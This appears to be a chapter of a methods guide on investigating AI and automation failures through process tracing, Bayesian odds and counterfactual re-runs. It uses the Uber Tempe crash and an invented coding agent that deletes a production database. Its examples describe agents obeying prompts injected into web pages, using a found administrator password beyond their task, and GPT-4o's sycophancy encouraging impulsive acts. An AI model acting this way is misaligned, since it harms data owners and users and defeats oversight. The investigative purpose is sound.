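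### What makes a test strong

Each of these tests combines a fact from the case with a general rule, such as "tapping the tablet leaves an entry in the log". Mahoney stresses that the test is no stronger than the rule. If tablets fail to log one tap in five, a missing entry no longer rules out a tap, and the hoop test becomes a straw in the wind.

Mahoney also argues that passing a hoop test can support an explanation, although the usual view is that it does little more than leave the explanation possible. The rarer the required evidence, the more support a pass gives. For example, inattention can explain the crash only if the operator was looking away at the critical time. She was looking down at the bottom of the console for 34% of the time the car was moving, so the explanation would pass a test based only on where she was looking at a single instant about a third of the time by chance.

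A more demanding test is whether she looked down without a break for most of the time that the woman was in view. Only seven of her 23 downward glances in the last three minutes lasted three seconds or more, and the final one lasted about five seconds. Passing this test therefore gives the explanation real support.

Failing a smoking-gun test weakens an explanation more when the missing evidence would usually exist if the explanation were true. If an AI agent got round a restriction, a written plan to do so would be a smoking gun for the explanation that it acted deliberately rather than by mistake. Finding no plan substantially weakens that explanation only if the model normally writes out its reasoning in full.

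Passing several weak tests can also strengthen an explanation. The streaming records alone do not prove that the operator was watching her phone, but she had also put it low in the console and kept looking towards that spot. The NTSB found a slot there that would have held a phone in good view of the driver's seat. A false explanation might pass one such test by luck, but as Mahoney observes, it is unlikely to pass many. This reasoning requires the tests to be reasonably independent, because ten log entries that all depend on one faulty clock provide little more evidence than one entry.

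### When more than one explanation is true

Collier's table lists how each test result affects rival explanations, on the assumption that only one explanation can be true. In *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, Zaks (2017) considers such mutually exclusive explanations exceedingly rare in social science, and they seem no more common in accidents. For the Tempe crash, for example, the NTSB named one probable cause and five contributing factors.

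Zaks's framework, as Collier summarises it in a later note, recognises that rivals may be mutually exclusive, coincident, congruent or inclusive. If we take these words in their ordinary sense, the Tempe crash has an example of each:

- **Mutually exclusive.** At any instant in the five seconds before she looked up, the operator could have been looking at the tablet or at the space below it, but not at both. Evidence for one counts directly against the other.
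- **Coincident.** The software failed to predict the woman's path while the operator failed to watch the road, and neither failure produced the other. Proof of one says almost nothing about the other.
- **Congruent.** The braking hold and the operator's inattention fit together, because Uber's design relied on the operator to act when the software held back. Each failure mattered more because of the other.
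- **Inclusive.** The explanation that blames weak supervision contains the one that blames inattention. Evidence that the operator was looking at her phone supports both, but it does not show that better supervision would have stopped her.

Treating all rival explanations as mutually exclusive can lead to a serious error. An investigator with strong evidence against the operator might clear the software, even though both failed at the same time. This error is tempting when the case involves a person who broke the rules and the company that wrote them.

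The opposite error is to say that everything contributed. Nobody can refute a list of contributory factors that has no criteria for excluding any. Each factor should therefore be put through its own hoop test. The NTSB eliminated several candidates, including the operator's licence and training, fatigue, and the mechanical condition of the car.

Investigators should decide how the rival explanations are related before they weigh the evidence, for much the same reason that they should write down their predictions. Zaks reanalysed a well-known study of the Fashoda crisis, an 1898 confrontation between Britain and France in Sudan. The same evidence led to new and sometimes contradictory conclusions once Zaks allowed for different relationships between the explanations.

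### Does a complete sequence show causation?

The most serious objection to process tracing is that proving every step in a chain occurred does not show that any step caused the next. Crasnow accepts that researchers need evidence that the parts of a process were connected as well as present. But it is not obvious what evidence of a connection would look like. Saying that one event caused another usually means that the second would not have happened without the first, and the records of a case cover only what did happen.

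The philosopher Rosa Runhardt, who raised the objection to the study of the Second Chechen War, recommends comparing the case with similar ones in which the suspected step did not occur. Wang replies that close enough matches are hard to find, because complex events nearly always differ in some other way that matters. Wang also argues that other kinds of evidence may be relevant.

Investigators can break a long causal link within the case into shorter ones. Mahoney gives the example of a medical examiner who establishes that a knife wound was enough to sever the jugular vein and that the severed vein was enough to cause death, so the wound was enough to cause death. The same reasoning works for necessary conditions. Suppose that only an administrator's account could have deleted the customer database in the earlier example, and that the agent could have gained access to one only through an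 unprotected password file. Then the deletion could not have happened without that file.

Short causal links are easier to judge because common knowledge often covers them. Everyone knows that a severed jugular can kill. Engineers who can read a car's braking rules know what the software will do when it recognises an emergency. But there is no comparable rule for what a language model will do with an ambiguous request, so an investigator can divide the model's behaviour into ever smaller steps and still reach one that nobody can confirm from general knowledge or a known rule.

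Wang's remedy is to look for traces of a cause in the features of its outcome. Under certain background assumptions, outcome Y should have feature F if X caused it and lack F if X did not, so finding F makes it more likely that X was the cause. The idea draws on the philosopher David Lewis, who pointed out that effects usually vary with the details of their causes. For example, a rock thrown a moment earlier breaks a bottle a moment earlier, and a harder throw breaks it differently.

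Wang illustrates the method with Vesla Weaver's study of why the United States passed a series of harsh crime laws between about 1965 and 1972. One explanation is that crime was rising. Another is that politicians were following voters who resented the civil rights movement. Weaver argued instead that conservative politicians who had lost the fight over civil rights took up crime as a way to regain control. The evidence fits this account better. Lawmakers introduced nearly 100 federal bills against rioting, although crime was growing fastest in rural areas and in offences against property. They also rewrote a major bill so that federal money went to state governments rather than directly to cities, a change too technical for angry voters to have demanded. Polls showed little public concern about crime until 1966, after the first proposals.

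The argument depends on what we would expect to see if Weaver's account were wrong. Politicians who cared only about crime might also have focused on riots, because riots attracted so much attention. In that case, the riot bills would be weaker evidence for Weaver's account. The change in funding is harder to explain by concern about crime alone. Wang acknowledges that a description such as "designed for racial control" already involves interpretation, so two researchers might disagree even about which features the laws had.

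The method can be tested on the failed AI system in the Tempe crash. If the hold prevented emergency braking, the absence of braking should have begun when the software recognised the emergency, lasted one second, and ended with an alert and a plan to slow gradually. The log shows this pattern. A brake fault or a slow computer could also have prevented hard braking, but neither would be likely to last one second and end with an alert. The test is convincing because the expected features come from rules that Uber's engineers wrote.

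It also works fairly well for the operator's late reaction. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. A second is a plausible time for someone to notice a person in the road and turn the wheel. The alert sounded only 0.18 seconds before she steered, which is hardly enough time to respond to a sound. The timing therefore suggests that she was reacting to what she saw and would have reacted sooner if she had looked up sooner.

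The method is much less successful at testing whether weak supervision contributed. If Uber's failure to check its operators led this one to neglect the road, she should have looked away habitually, not just once. Her behaviour fits this. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. But other causes would have left the same pattern. The NTSB cites research showing that people monitor automated systems poorly, especially systems that seldom fail, and some operators might ignore the road however often a supervisor checked. The NTSB's conclusion that poor oversight contributed to her distraction is reasonable, but it relies more on general knowledge about organisations than on evidence from the crash.

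Features may also be too coarse to separate two faults in the same software. The software discarded the woman's history, and it did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. Either fault could have contributed to the late recognition, and the log would look much the same whichever mattered more. Uber later simulated the crash with a newer version, which recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This supports the general explanation that the perception software was at fault. But Uber had corrected both faults in that version and changed how it combined data from different sensors, so the simulation does not show which correction would have saved her.

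The method is particularly useful for AI agents because it can identify the actual cause of an outcome that might have happened without it. Wang discusses this problem in people, who often take another route to a goal when one is blocked. Coding agents can do the same. An agent that finds no password in one file may search the next, so removing the first file might not have saved the database. The deletion command would still show which account the agent used, and investigators could trace that account to the file that held its password.

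That evidence would not show whether a vague instruction had led the agent to look for a password in the first place, and neither would a complete log. To test that link, investigators would need to compare the model's behaviour under vague and clear instructions, which they could do by running the same model many times on similar tasks.

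## Weighing the evidence with Bayes' rule

An investigation usually produces several pieces of evidence of different strengths, some of which may conflict. The four tests help to judge each piece but do not show how to combine the pieces. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, provides a way to do so. A growing number of political scientists regard it as the logic behind process tracing, and a few have applied it to case studies with explicit numbers. The arithmetic is simple, but most of the numbers are judgements, and methodologists disagree about whether writing them down makes the conclusions more reliable.

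### The rule and the procedure

The rule is easiest to use in terms of odds. For two explanations, A and B, and a piece of evidence E:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

The odds of explanation A against explanation B after seeing evidence E are P(A | E) / P(B | E), where P(A | E) means the probability of A given E. These odds equal the odds before the evidence multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of E if A is true divided by its probability if B is true. Suppose an investigator considers the two explanations equally likely and then finds a log entry that is four times as probable under A as under B. The odds become 4 to 1, so A has a probability of 80% if no third explanation is possible.

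In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) explain how to use the rule in a case study. The investigator first lists specific rival explanations. Comparing an explanation with its negation does not work, because an explanation can be false in countless ways, each implying different evidence. Suppose the police find a murder suspect's glove at the scene. If the suspect is innocent, how surprising the glove is depends on who else might have done it, since a bitter ex-spouse could have planted it and a stranger probably could not. The explanations must not overlap, and an investigator who later thinks of a new one has to restart the calculation.

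Each explanation then needs a prior, the probability assigned to it before considering the evidence. Investigators can give every explanation the same prior, choose priors that reflect what they already know, or try several sets to see whether the conclusion changes. They can also report only the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own priors.

To estimate a likelihood, the investigator supposes that an explanation is true and asks how surprising the evidence would then be. With testimony, the evidence is that a source made a statement, which may be false. If an AI agent wrote in its log that a database was a test database, the investigator therefore estimates how likely the agent would be to *write* that under each explanation. The investigator must also account for evidence already used, because a finding that would have been surprising on its own may be unsurprising after an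 earlier one.

Fairfield and Charman recommend expressing the weight of evidence in decibels, as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 is 10 decibels, 1,000 is 30, and 2 is about 3. Investigators can then add weights instead of multiplying ratios. People perceive loudness on a roughly logarithmic scale, and Fairfield and Charman think the analogy with sound makes the strength of evidence easier to judge. They suggest treating about 30 decibels as decisive. They also cite the statistician I. J. Good's view that one decibel, a shift from even odds to about 5 to 4, is the smallest change anyone can reliably judge.

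### The four tests on one scale

On this scale, the four tests differ only in degree. The probabilities in the table are invented to show a typical example of each.

| Test | Probability of the evidence if the explanation is true | Probability if the rival is true | Weight if found (decibels) | Weight if missing (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | +1.8 | −1.8 |
| Hoop | 0.99 | 0.50 | +3.0 | −17.0 |
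| Smoking gun | 0.50 | 0.01 | +17.0 | −3.0 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.99 | 0.01 | +20.0 | −20.0 |

In the hoop test, the probability of finding the evidence if the hypothesis is false is 0.50. If that probability falls gradually to 0.01, the test becomes doubly decisive, with no natural boundary between the two types. This is why passing a hoop test gives more support when the required evidence is rare, as Mahoney argued.

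Fairfield and Charman consider the labels unnecessary, and labels can also mislead. In one published example of a smoking gun, the evidence had a probability of 0.2 if the explanation was true and 0.05 if it was false. The likelihood ratio is 4, or 6 decibels, which is noticeable but far from decisive.

### An invented example

The following version of the deleted-database example, including all its numbers, is invented. A coding agent has again deleted a company's live database, which engineers call the production database. The investigators consider three explanations and give each a prior of one third:

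- **H1, ambiguous instruction.** An employee asked the agent to clear out old data, and the agent took this to include the production database.
- **H2, injected text.** A web page or document that the agent read contained hidden instructions to delete the database.
- **H3, wrong label.** The tool that lists the company's databases labelled production as "test", and the agent relied on the label.

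| Evidence | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's log calls the database "test" | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| A search finds no injected text | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The label turns out to be misconfigured | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Product of the three | 0.01425 | 0.000125 | 0.513 |
| Probability after the evidence | 2.7% | 0.02% | 97.3% |

An agent that misread its instruction might well call the database "test", but one following an attacker's text would have little reason to. If injected text had caused the deletion, the search would probably have found it. The search might also have found some under the other explanations, because an agent can read hostile text without acting on it. The investigators think labels are seldom wrong, so they would expect to find a wrong one only 5% of the time if something else caused the deletion. If a wrong label did cause it, they put the probability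 of finding one at 0.9 rather than 1, because someone might have corrected the label before they looked.

Dividing each product by the sum of all three gives the probabilities in the last row. The wrong label has a probability of about 97% and is favored over the ambiguous instruction by 36 to 1, or 15.6 decibels. The misconfigured label contributes 12.6 of those decibels and the log entry 3.0. The result of the search for injected text is equally probable under both explanations, so it contributes nothing to this comparison, but it is strong evidence against injected text. By Fairfield and Charman's standard, 15.6 decibels is substantial but not decisive.

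### What happens when a number changes

Most of the case against the ambiguous instruction depends on the estimate that labels are rarely wrong. If an engineer who knows the company's systems put the chance of finding a wrong label under H1 at 0.3 rather than 0.05, the odds would fall from 36:1 to 6:1, and the probability of H3 would fall to about 86%.

Even if every label in the company were wrong, the wrong label would remain the leading explanation, with a probability of about 64%, because the log entry still favours it. The investigators can therefore be more confident that the wrong label is the most probable of the three explanations than that its probability is close to 97%.

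But changing one number at a time can hide a problem. Suppose past incidents suggest that ambiguous instructions cause ten times as many deletions as wrong labels. With the original likelihoods, this prior reduces the probability of H3 to 78%. If we also use the engineer's estimate, it falls to about 37%, and the ambiguous instruction becomes the most probable explanation.

The calculation also helps the team decide what to check next. They could inspect the labels on the company's other databases. If 3 out of 60 are wrong, the original estimate looks reasonable, and if 18 are wrong, the engineer's does. A second search for injected text might take just as long and would probably change very little.

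### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the likelihoods is correct only if each one takes into account the evidence already used. Suppose the agent's final report to the employee also calls the database "test". The agent probably based the report on the same information as the log, so investigators who have read the log should expect the report to use the same word under every explanation. The report's likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the odds for the wrong label should stay at about 36 to 1. If the investigators instead gave the report the same likelihoods as the log entry, they would double the odds to 72 to 1.

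The table itself may contain a less obvious case of double counting. Even if the ambiguous instruction caused the deletion, the label could have been wrong too, and an agent that saw a wrong label would probably have called the database "test". The log entry therefore makes a wrong label more likely under H1 as well. Suppose an agent that sees a wrong label uses the word "test" 90% of the time. Under H1, the chance of a wrong label given the log entry is then 0.05 × 0.9 / 0.3, or 15%, rather than the 5% used in the original calculation. This lowers the odds for H3 over H1 from 36:1 to 12:1.

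### A real application: Chile's 2005 tax reform

*Explicit Bayesian Analysis in Qualitative Case Research* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) applies the procedure to Chile's abolition of a tax subsidy for share owners in the richest 0.5%. The right-wing opposition, which held a majority in the Senate, had long resisted the change but voted for it in 2005. Fairfield had attributed this to President Lagos's appeal to fairness during that year's presidential campaign. The opposition's candidate was blaming the government for inequality, so Lagos publicly challenged him to help end the subsidy, and the opposition feared losing votes if it refused.

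The analysis compares this explanation with three rivals: that Chile's stable institutions encouraged cooperation, that parties followed the interests of the median voter, and that the opposition's wealthy supporters no longer had much to lose. One of its six pieces of evidence is that governments had considered abolishing the subsidy several times since 1990 and had given up because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman judge this a thousand times as probable under the campaign explanation as under the institutional one, because the institutions had not changed since then. They judge it only about twice as probable (3 decibels) as under the explanation about wealthy supporters, because those supporters' interest in the subsidy might not have declined enough until 2005.

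They count an opposition deputy's admission that the party had accepted the reform "so as not to harm the presidential option" as about 30 decibels of evidence against every rival explanation. They give similar statements from the government side only 10 decibels, because officials had an incentive to tell a story that made the government look effective. They also count statements from a finance official and from Lagos as one piece of evidence, since the two men had probably discussed the matter and shared an analysis.

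With equal priors, the campaign explanation finishes at least 115 decibels ahead of each rival, which means odds of more than 300 billion to 1. Even with a prior that puts it 50 decibels behind, it finishes 65 decibels ahead. These figures assume that exactly one of the four explanations is true, so they do not measure the chance that Fairfield is wrong. Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that several causes could have worked together. The chance that the correct explanation is missing from the list must also be far greater than one in 300 billion.

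As a check, they repeated the analysis with the evidence in a different order, which should not affect the result. For some explanations, their initial estimates of the overall probability of the evidence differed between the two analyses by several orders of magnitude. They then adjusted both sets of numbers until the results agreed. The check exposed inconsistencies in their judgement, but the final agreement is not independent confirmation, because they adjusted the numbers to reach it.

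The exercise did improve on an earlier analysis. Fairfield had used the four tests and treated the statements from the government side as strong support and the earlier failures to abolish the subsidy as weak support. Comparing specific rival explanations largely reversed that judgement.

### Adding data from other cases

Bayes' rule can also combine clues from one case with data on many. As Fairfield and Charman describe it, a model by Humphreys and Jacobs (2015) sorts cases into four types according to how each would respond to a treatment. Suppose the treatment is giving an agent access to a live database and the outcome is data loss. Access might cause a loss, prevent one, or make no difference, because the company would lose data either way or keep it either way. Researchers can't observe a company's type directly, but they can use data on many companies to help estimate how common each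 type is, and clues from inside a case to help infer that case's type.

In another invented example, suppose that 10% of companies that give agents access lose data in a year, compared with 2% of those that do not. If the two groups are otherwise alike and access never prevents a loss, eight in ten of the losses among companies with access would not have happened without it. The prior odds that access caused a particular loss are therefore 4 to 1. Suppose the log then shows that the agent ran the deletion command. The probability of finding this is 0.9 if access made the difference and 0.2 if the company would have lost data anyway, so the odds rise to 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

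The usual obstacles to statistics remain, because the two groups may differ in other ways and investigators seldom know the loss rates. Fairfield and Charman also find the model more complicated than necessary for explaining a single case, because it was built to estimate effects across a population as well.

### Zaks's critique and the reply

Zaks (*Updating Bayesian(s)*, 2020) accepts that Bayesian process tracing is a useful framework for moving back and forth between theory and evidence, but concludes that it currently introduces more bias than it corrects. Zaks also considers what researchers give up by spending time learning it. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (*Understanding Bayesianism*, 2021) defend the method and try to clarify points such as what it means for explanations to exclude one another and how to compare more than two.

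The calculation requires mutually exclusive explanations, but causes often work together. In the invented case, it might have taken both the ambiguous instruction and the wrong label for the agent to delete the database. Bennett (2022) argues in *A Seminal Achievement* that explanations can exclude one another even if they share causes, as long as they differ in how those causes work. For example, "the label alone" and "the label together with the instruction" share a cause, but at most one of them is true.

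This answers the logical objection, but three causes can operate alone or together in seven ways, and in practice the evidence may not distinguish between them. If the team adds to the invented example the hypothesis that both causes operated together, with the same prior and likelihoods as the wrong label alone, each of these two hypotheses ends up with a probability of about 49%. The team would have good evidence that the label mattered, but it would not know whether a clearer instruction would have saved the database.

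Bennett is right that the number of comparisons need not become unmanageable as explanations multiply. An investigator who compares one explanation with each of the others can calculate the remaining likelihood ratios from those results, so ten explanations require nine comparisons for each piece of evidence rather than 45.

Zaks also questions the claim that the order of the evidence makes no difference. Order doesn't matter mathematically, but the Chilean analysis shows that it can affect the estimates people make.

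The method's advocates largely accept the criticism that its numbers are arbitrary. Fairfield and Charman say that social scientists have no clear procedure for turning qualitative information into precise probabilities, and that numbers may disguise ambiguity "with false precision". They argue that giving a range instead of a single number does not solve the problem, because the ends of the range are arbitrary too.

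The method also takes time to learn. Fairfield and Charman found that a day or two of intensive workshops was not enough, and that people's reasoning may get worse before it gets better. Their analysis of the Chilean case alone is longer than the original article, which covered that case and three others. In a reply published alongside Bennett's essay, they are nevertheless more optimistic than they were in 2017, partly because they have seen how often case-study researchers count evidence as support without asking whether a rival hypothesis explains it better. Bennett expects most researchers to use the logic informally, or to calculate weights for only a few pieces of evidence.

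### When numbers help an incident team

A team does not need a calculation if all the strong evidence favours one explanation or if all the evidence is weak. Numbers are more useful when the evidence is mixed. Jacobs, writing in the same symposium as Bennett, points out that a narrative built around one explanation can make mixed evidence look more conclusive than it is. But in these cases small changes in the estimates can reverse the result, so the team should test several sets of numbers and report what it finds.

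Fairfield and Charman see more value in using numbers to locate a disagreement. Two engineers who argue about whether the label caused the incident may find that they disagree only about how often labels are wrong, which they can check.

Investigators of AI failures can also measure some likelihoods that a historian would have to guess. They could give the agent the same ambiguous instruction a hundred times with the production database correctly labelled, and count how often it calls the database "test". They could plant harmless injections in copies of the documents and count how often their search finds them. They would probably still have to judge the priors themselves, and they couldn't use these measurements to show that their list of explanations is complete.

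A team that uses numbers should report the likelihood ratios for the few findings that matter most, with reasons and a plausible range for each. A single percentage can make an investigation look more thorough than it was. In the invented case, the wrong-label explanation reached 97% although none of the three findings showed that the agent had ever read the label. Before refining the estimates, the team should check the tool's records to see whether the tool sent the label to the agent.

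## Asking what would have happened otherwise

Even when one explanation is clearly the most probable, the failure might have happened without the cause it identifies. If a wrong label led the agent to delete the company's database, a correct label should have prevented the deletion, unless something else would have led the agent to run the same command. Nobody observed what would have happened with the correct label, so investigators have to argue for an answer or, where they can restore the system, correct the label and run the system again.

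### The but-for test

The but-for test asks whether the outcome would still have occurred without the suspected cause. Lawyers use it to decide whether someone's conduct caused an injury, and political scientists use it, often implicitly, to explain wars. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that researchers who cannot experiment must either find other real cases in which the suspected cause was absent or imagine this case without it. Nobody can observe the outcome of an imagined case, so the credibility of a claim about it depends on general principles, such as how people respond to incentives, and on facts about the actual case.

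The imagined change must also be compatible with everything the argument holds fixed. Fearon calls this "cotenability", a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, and illustrates it with a dispute about the First World War. Stephen Van Evera blamed the war largely on a "cult of the offensive", the widespread belief that striking first brought a great advantage. He argued that leaders who understood the strength of defence would have mobilised more slowly, and that the crisis of 1914 would probably have stayed small. Scott Sagan replied that purely defensive armies might have been unable to make credible threats on behalf of their allies, which could have led to other wars. If Sagan is right, we cannot remove the cult of the offensive and leave the rest of 1914 unchanged.

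Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for counterfactual arguments in 1996. The philosopher Virmajoki lists and criticises them in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020). The table applies the criteria to the claim that the Tempe crash would not have happened if Uber had kept two operators in each car.

| Criterion | What it requires | The second operator |
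|---|---|---|
| Clarity | State exactly what changes and which outcome should change with it | A second operator records unusual events, and the car misses the woman |
| Logical consistency | The assumptions must fit the change and each other | If the second operator keeps the records, the driver has less to do, so the driver's workload changes too |
| Minimal rewrite | Alter as few established facts as possible | A small change, since Uber had used two operators until about five months earlier |
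| Theoretical consistency | Use principles that fit established theory | People monitor automated systems poorly, but a colleague in the car might discourage phone use |
| Statistical consistency | Use principles that fit established statistics | Needs rates of phone use with one operator and with two, which the NTSB report does not give |
| Projectability | The principles must have implications that someone can test elsewhere | Drivers in two-person crews should have looked away less often, which old recordings might show |

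The claim is plausible, but the last two rows show what evidence is missing.

Fearon's reason for the minimal-rewrite rule is practical, in that an argument is easier to defend when it needs fewer changes. It is therefore usually easier to imagine events without one decision than without a force such as nationalism. Virmajoki objects that the rule is not universal, because even a far-fetched change helps to explain the outcome if it would have altered that outcome. Incident investigators have another reason to follow the rule, because small changes are often the ones that somebody could have made.

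Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, recommends keeping counterfactual predictions short-term, asking whether people would have reacted in ways that brought events back to their original course, and testing each "what if" against competing ones. Levy also warns of "counterfactuals of convenience", which people construct to support a view they already hold. For example, a company might ask what would have happened if the user had written a clearer request, but not if the agent had had fewer permissions.

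The but-for test can also count too many things as causes. Pascal suggested that history would have been different if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, which under this test would make her nose a cause of the First World War. Fearon suggests counting an event as a cause only if it made that particular outcome substantially more likely. The company's decision to build a website passes the but-for test as a cause of the database deletion, but it made the deletion hardly more likely than countless other outcomes.

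### Two causes that would each have sufficed

Suppose the agent reads two web pages, each with a hidden instruction to delete the customer database, and either instruction would have been enough on its own. Removing just one page would not have prevented the deletion, so neither passes the but-for test, although together they caused it.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual cause that handles such cases. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use a modified version of it to assign responsibility among AI agents, robots and their supervisors. Under this version, a set of conditions caused an outcome if:

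1. the conditions and the outcome both occurred;
2. changing the conditions would have prevented the outcome, with some chosen set of other facts (possibly none) held as they actually were;
3. no smaller part of the set meets the second requirement.

Removing both pages prevents the deletion, but removing only one does not, so the two pages together are the cause. Du and Chen also calculate a degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the sum of the number of conditions in the cause and the number of facts held fixed. Each page gets 1/2, while a page that caused the deletion alone would get 1. These degrees are not shares of blame and need not add up to 1.

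Now suppose the agent obeyed the first page immediately and never opened the second. Removing the first page would not have saved the database, because the agent would have opened the second page next and obeyed it. But the definition lets us hold fixed the fact that the agent never opened the second page. If we do, removing the first page prevents the deletion, so the first page alone is the cause.

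This answer agrees with common sense and with what the log would show, but it breaks Fearon's rule of cotenability, because without the first page the agent would have opened the second. The definition identifies what caused the loss, but not what would have prevented it. A company that blocked only the first page would still have lost its data, so an incident report should cover both.

Correctly identifying a cause does not settle who is at fault. Du and Chen describe a malicious agent that issues a harmful command only if a particular colleague has sent a message, so the colleague's innocent message passes the but-for test. They therefore blame an agent only if it also broke a duty, and they treat a missing action, such as a halt command that nobody sent, as a possible cause only if someone had a duty to act. Investigators need this standard whenever they cite a missing action as a cause.

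### Running the system again

Suppose the investigators restore the agent to its state before the incident and run the same task 100 times with one hostile web page in place. The agent deletes the database in 40 runs. They then replace the page with a harmless one of similar length and run the task another 100 times. The agent deletes the database in 4 of those runs.

The figure they want is the *probability of necessity*, which is the probability that a failure that happened with the page present would not have happened without it. Imagine that each run had its own fixed sequence of chance events, and that we could see how it would end both with and without the page. Of every 100 runs, 40 fail with the page. At most 4 of those 40 would also fail without it, because only 4 in 100 fail without it at all. At least 36 of the 40 failures therefore needed the page:

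(0.40 − 0.04) / 0.40 = 0.90

The probability of necessity is at least 0.90, and exactly 0.90 if the page never prevents a deletion that would otherwise have happened. The earlier comparison of companies with and without agent access used the same arithmetic.

The calculation requires the factor to be set independently of other causes of failure. Re-runs can meet this condition because the investigators decide when the page is present. Past sessions that happened to include the page might not, since users who visit such sites may also write riskier requests. Under the cotenability rule, the replacement must also change nothing else that matters. The re-runs must resemble the incident too. The 0.90 figure is an average for runs of this kind and would be irrelevant if the log showed that the agent had never opened the page.

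With 100 runs in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the lower bound runs from about 0.73 to 0.96. A thousand runs in each group, with the same failure rates, would narrow it to between 0.86 and 0.93. Most of the uncertainty comes from the group without the page, which had only four failures, so extra runs are most useful in that group.

A high probability of necessity does not mean that the factor usually causes failure. The agent left the database alone in 60 of the 100 runs with the page.

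If the agent had read two hostile pages, the investigators would need to test all four combinations. Suppose they got these results:

| Pages present | Deletions in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 40 |
| First only | 38 |
| Second only | 39 |
| Neither | 4 |

Removing only the first page reduces the deletions from 40 to 39, which gives a lower bound of 0.025. An investigator who tested the pages one at a time might dismiss both, even though removing them together gives a lower bound of 0.90.

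One way to divide the effect between them is the Shapley value, which averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be introduced. The first page adds 34 deletions if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, an average of 17.5. The second page averages 18.5, and the two add up to the full difference of 36. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tested this method on a simulated process that failed only if two steps both went wrong. The method gave those steps almost equal credit, 0.44 and 0.45, and a third, irrelevant step almost none. The test shows that the calculation works when the causes have been built into the simulation, which is easier than diagnosing a real incident.

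### Restoring the same conditions

All these calculations assume that the investigators have restored the original conditions. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, checked how often this succeeds. They took all 71 failures from an archive of agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and reran the agents' recorded code without calling the model. With the archive's declared settings, 42 runs reproduced the original text output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 did.

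Most of the mismatches were unimportant. When Liu and Lu ignored the text output and compared only the database changes and test results, 66 runs matched with the declared settings and 70 with the resets. But reconstructions that match can still behave differently later. Two reconstructions of one run passed every check, although one had used a single login token throughout and the other had used 20. When Liu and Lu ran the same further commands in both, the original token could still add an entry to a playlist after a logout in one reconstruction but not in the other.

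Restoring the model itself can be harder. Shah points out that models on shared servers can give different answers to the same input even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. Investigators without a local copy should therefore run both the unchanged and the altered case many times and compare failure rates, rather than compare the altered runs with the one recorded failure.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) shows why that control matters. Canale and Soulis collected 62 failures by AI agents in a simulated retailer's back office, all from tasks that the agents failed repeatedly. Other models read the record of each failure and proposed replacing one action. The researchers restored the exact state before that action, made the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. They compared the result with a placebo, in which the agent repeated its original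 action and then continued five times. Agents restarted at randomly chosen steps with nothing changed succeeded 27.7% of the time, so a single restart that succeeds after one action is changed is weak evidence that the action caused the failure.

The placebo can also expose a harmful "repair". In one failure, the agent had not sent the customer a complete email. Seven models proposed a corrected email, and the agent then succeeded five times out of five, compared with once under the placebo. Another model instead changed the refund one step earlier, and the agent then failed all five times, although it had succeeded three times out of five with its original refund.

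A repair can succeed without reversing the original cause. For example, a driver can stop a car with failed brakes by steering it uphill. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their score measures whether an intervention works, and that a working intervention may not identify the earliest cause of the failure. Still, the score is more informative than the usual standard for such diagnoses, which is agreement with a human label. They cite a finding that on existing test sets, a program that always blamed the last step would be scored correct 67% to 96% of the time.

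### Restarting partway through a run

Serious failures are often too rare to study by re-running whole sessions. If the agent deletes a database once in 1,000 sessions, 100 re-runs from the beginning will probably produce no deletions. But suppose the record includes a point where the agent had read the hostile page and held an administrator's password, and that 40% of runs from that point end in deletion. Then 100 runs from that point would produce about 40 deletions, while getting that many from the beginning would take about 40,000 runs.

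The restart measures only what a factor does after the point where the run restarts. If a vague instruction led the agent to look for the password, investigators who remove the instruction after the agent has the password will underestimate its effect. They can instead divide the run into stages, estimate how often the agent passes from each stage to the next with and without the instruction, and multiply the rates for each condition. They should restart each stage from states recorded in several different runs, because a single state may be unusual.

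Restarts can also help locate the decisive step. Shah's method goes back to each step in turn, lets the model choose again and counts how often the run still fails. But restarting from an early, irrelevant step also makes the model choose again at every later step, including the one that mattered, so many steps will seem to have an effect. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference, after which the failure is effectively settled. In the example where a customer tricks a support agent into giving a refund, this is the step at which the agent decides to pay, not the later transfer of the money.

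Changing an earlier part of a conversation is harder, because the user might then have written something else. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a method that alters one of a model's earlier replies and replays the user's later messages unchanged. This isolates the reply's effect on the model, but it does not show what would have happened if the user had reacted to the change.

### Three cases from developers' own accounts

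#### GPT-4o's flattery

Rolling back an update is a large-scale re-run. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT-4o update that made the model excessively flattering also led it to validate users' doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April 2025, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It reported that the restored version gave more balanced answers. This is good evidence that the update as a whole caused the change, since users' requests can hardly have changed so much in a few days.

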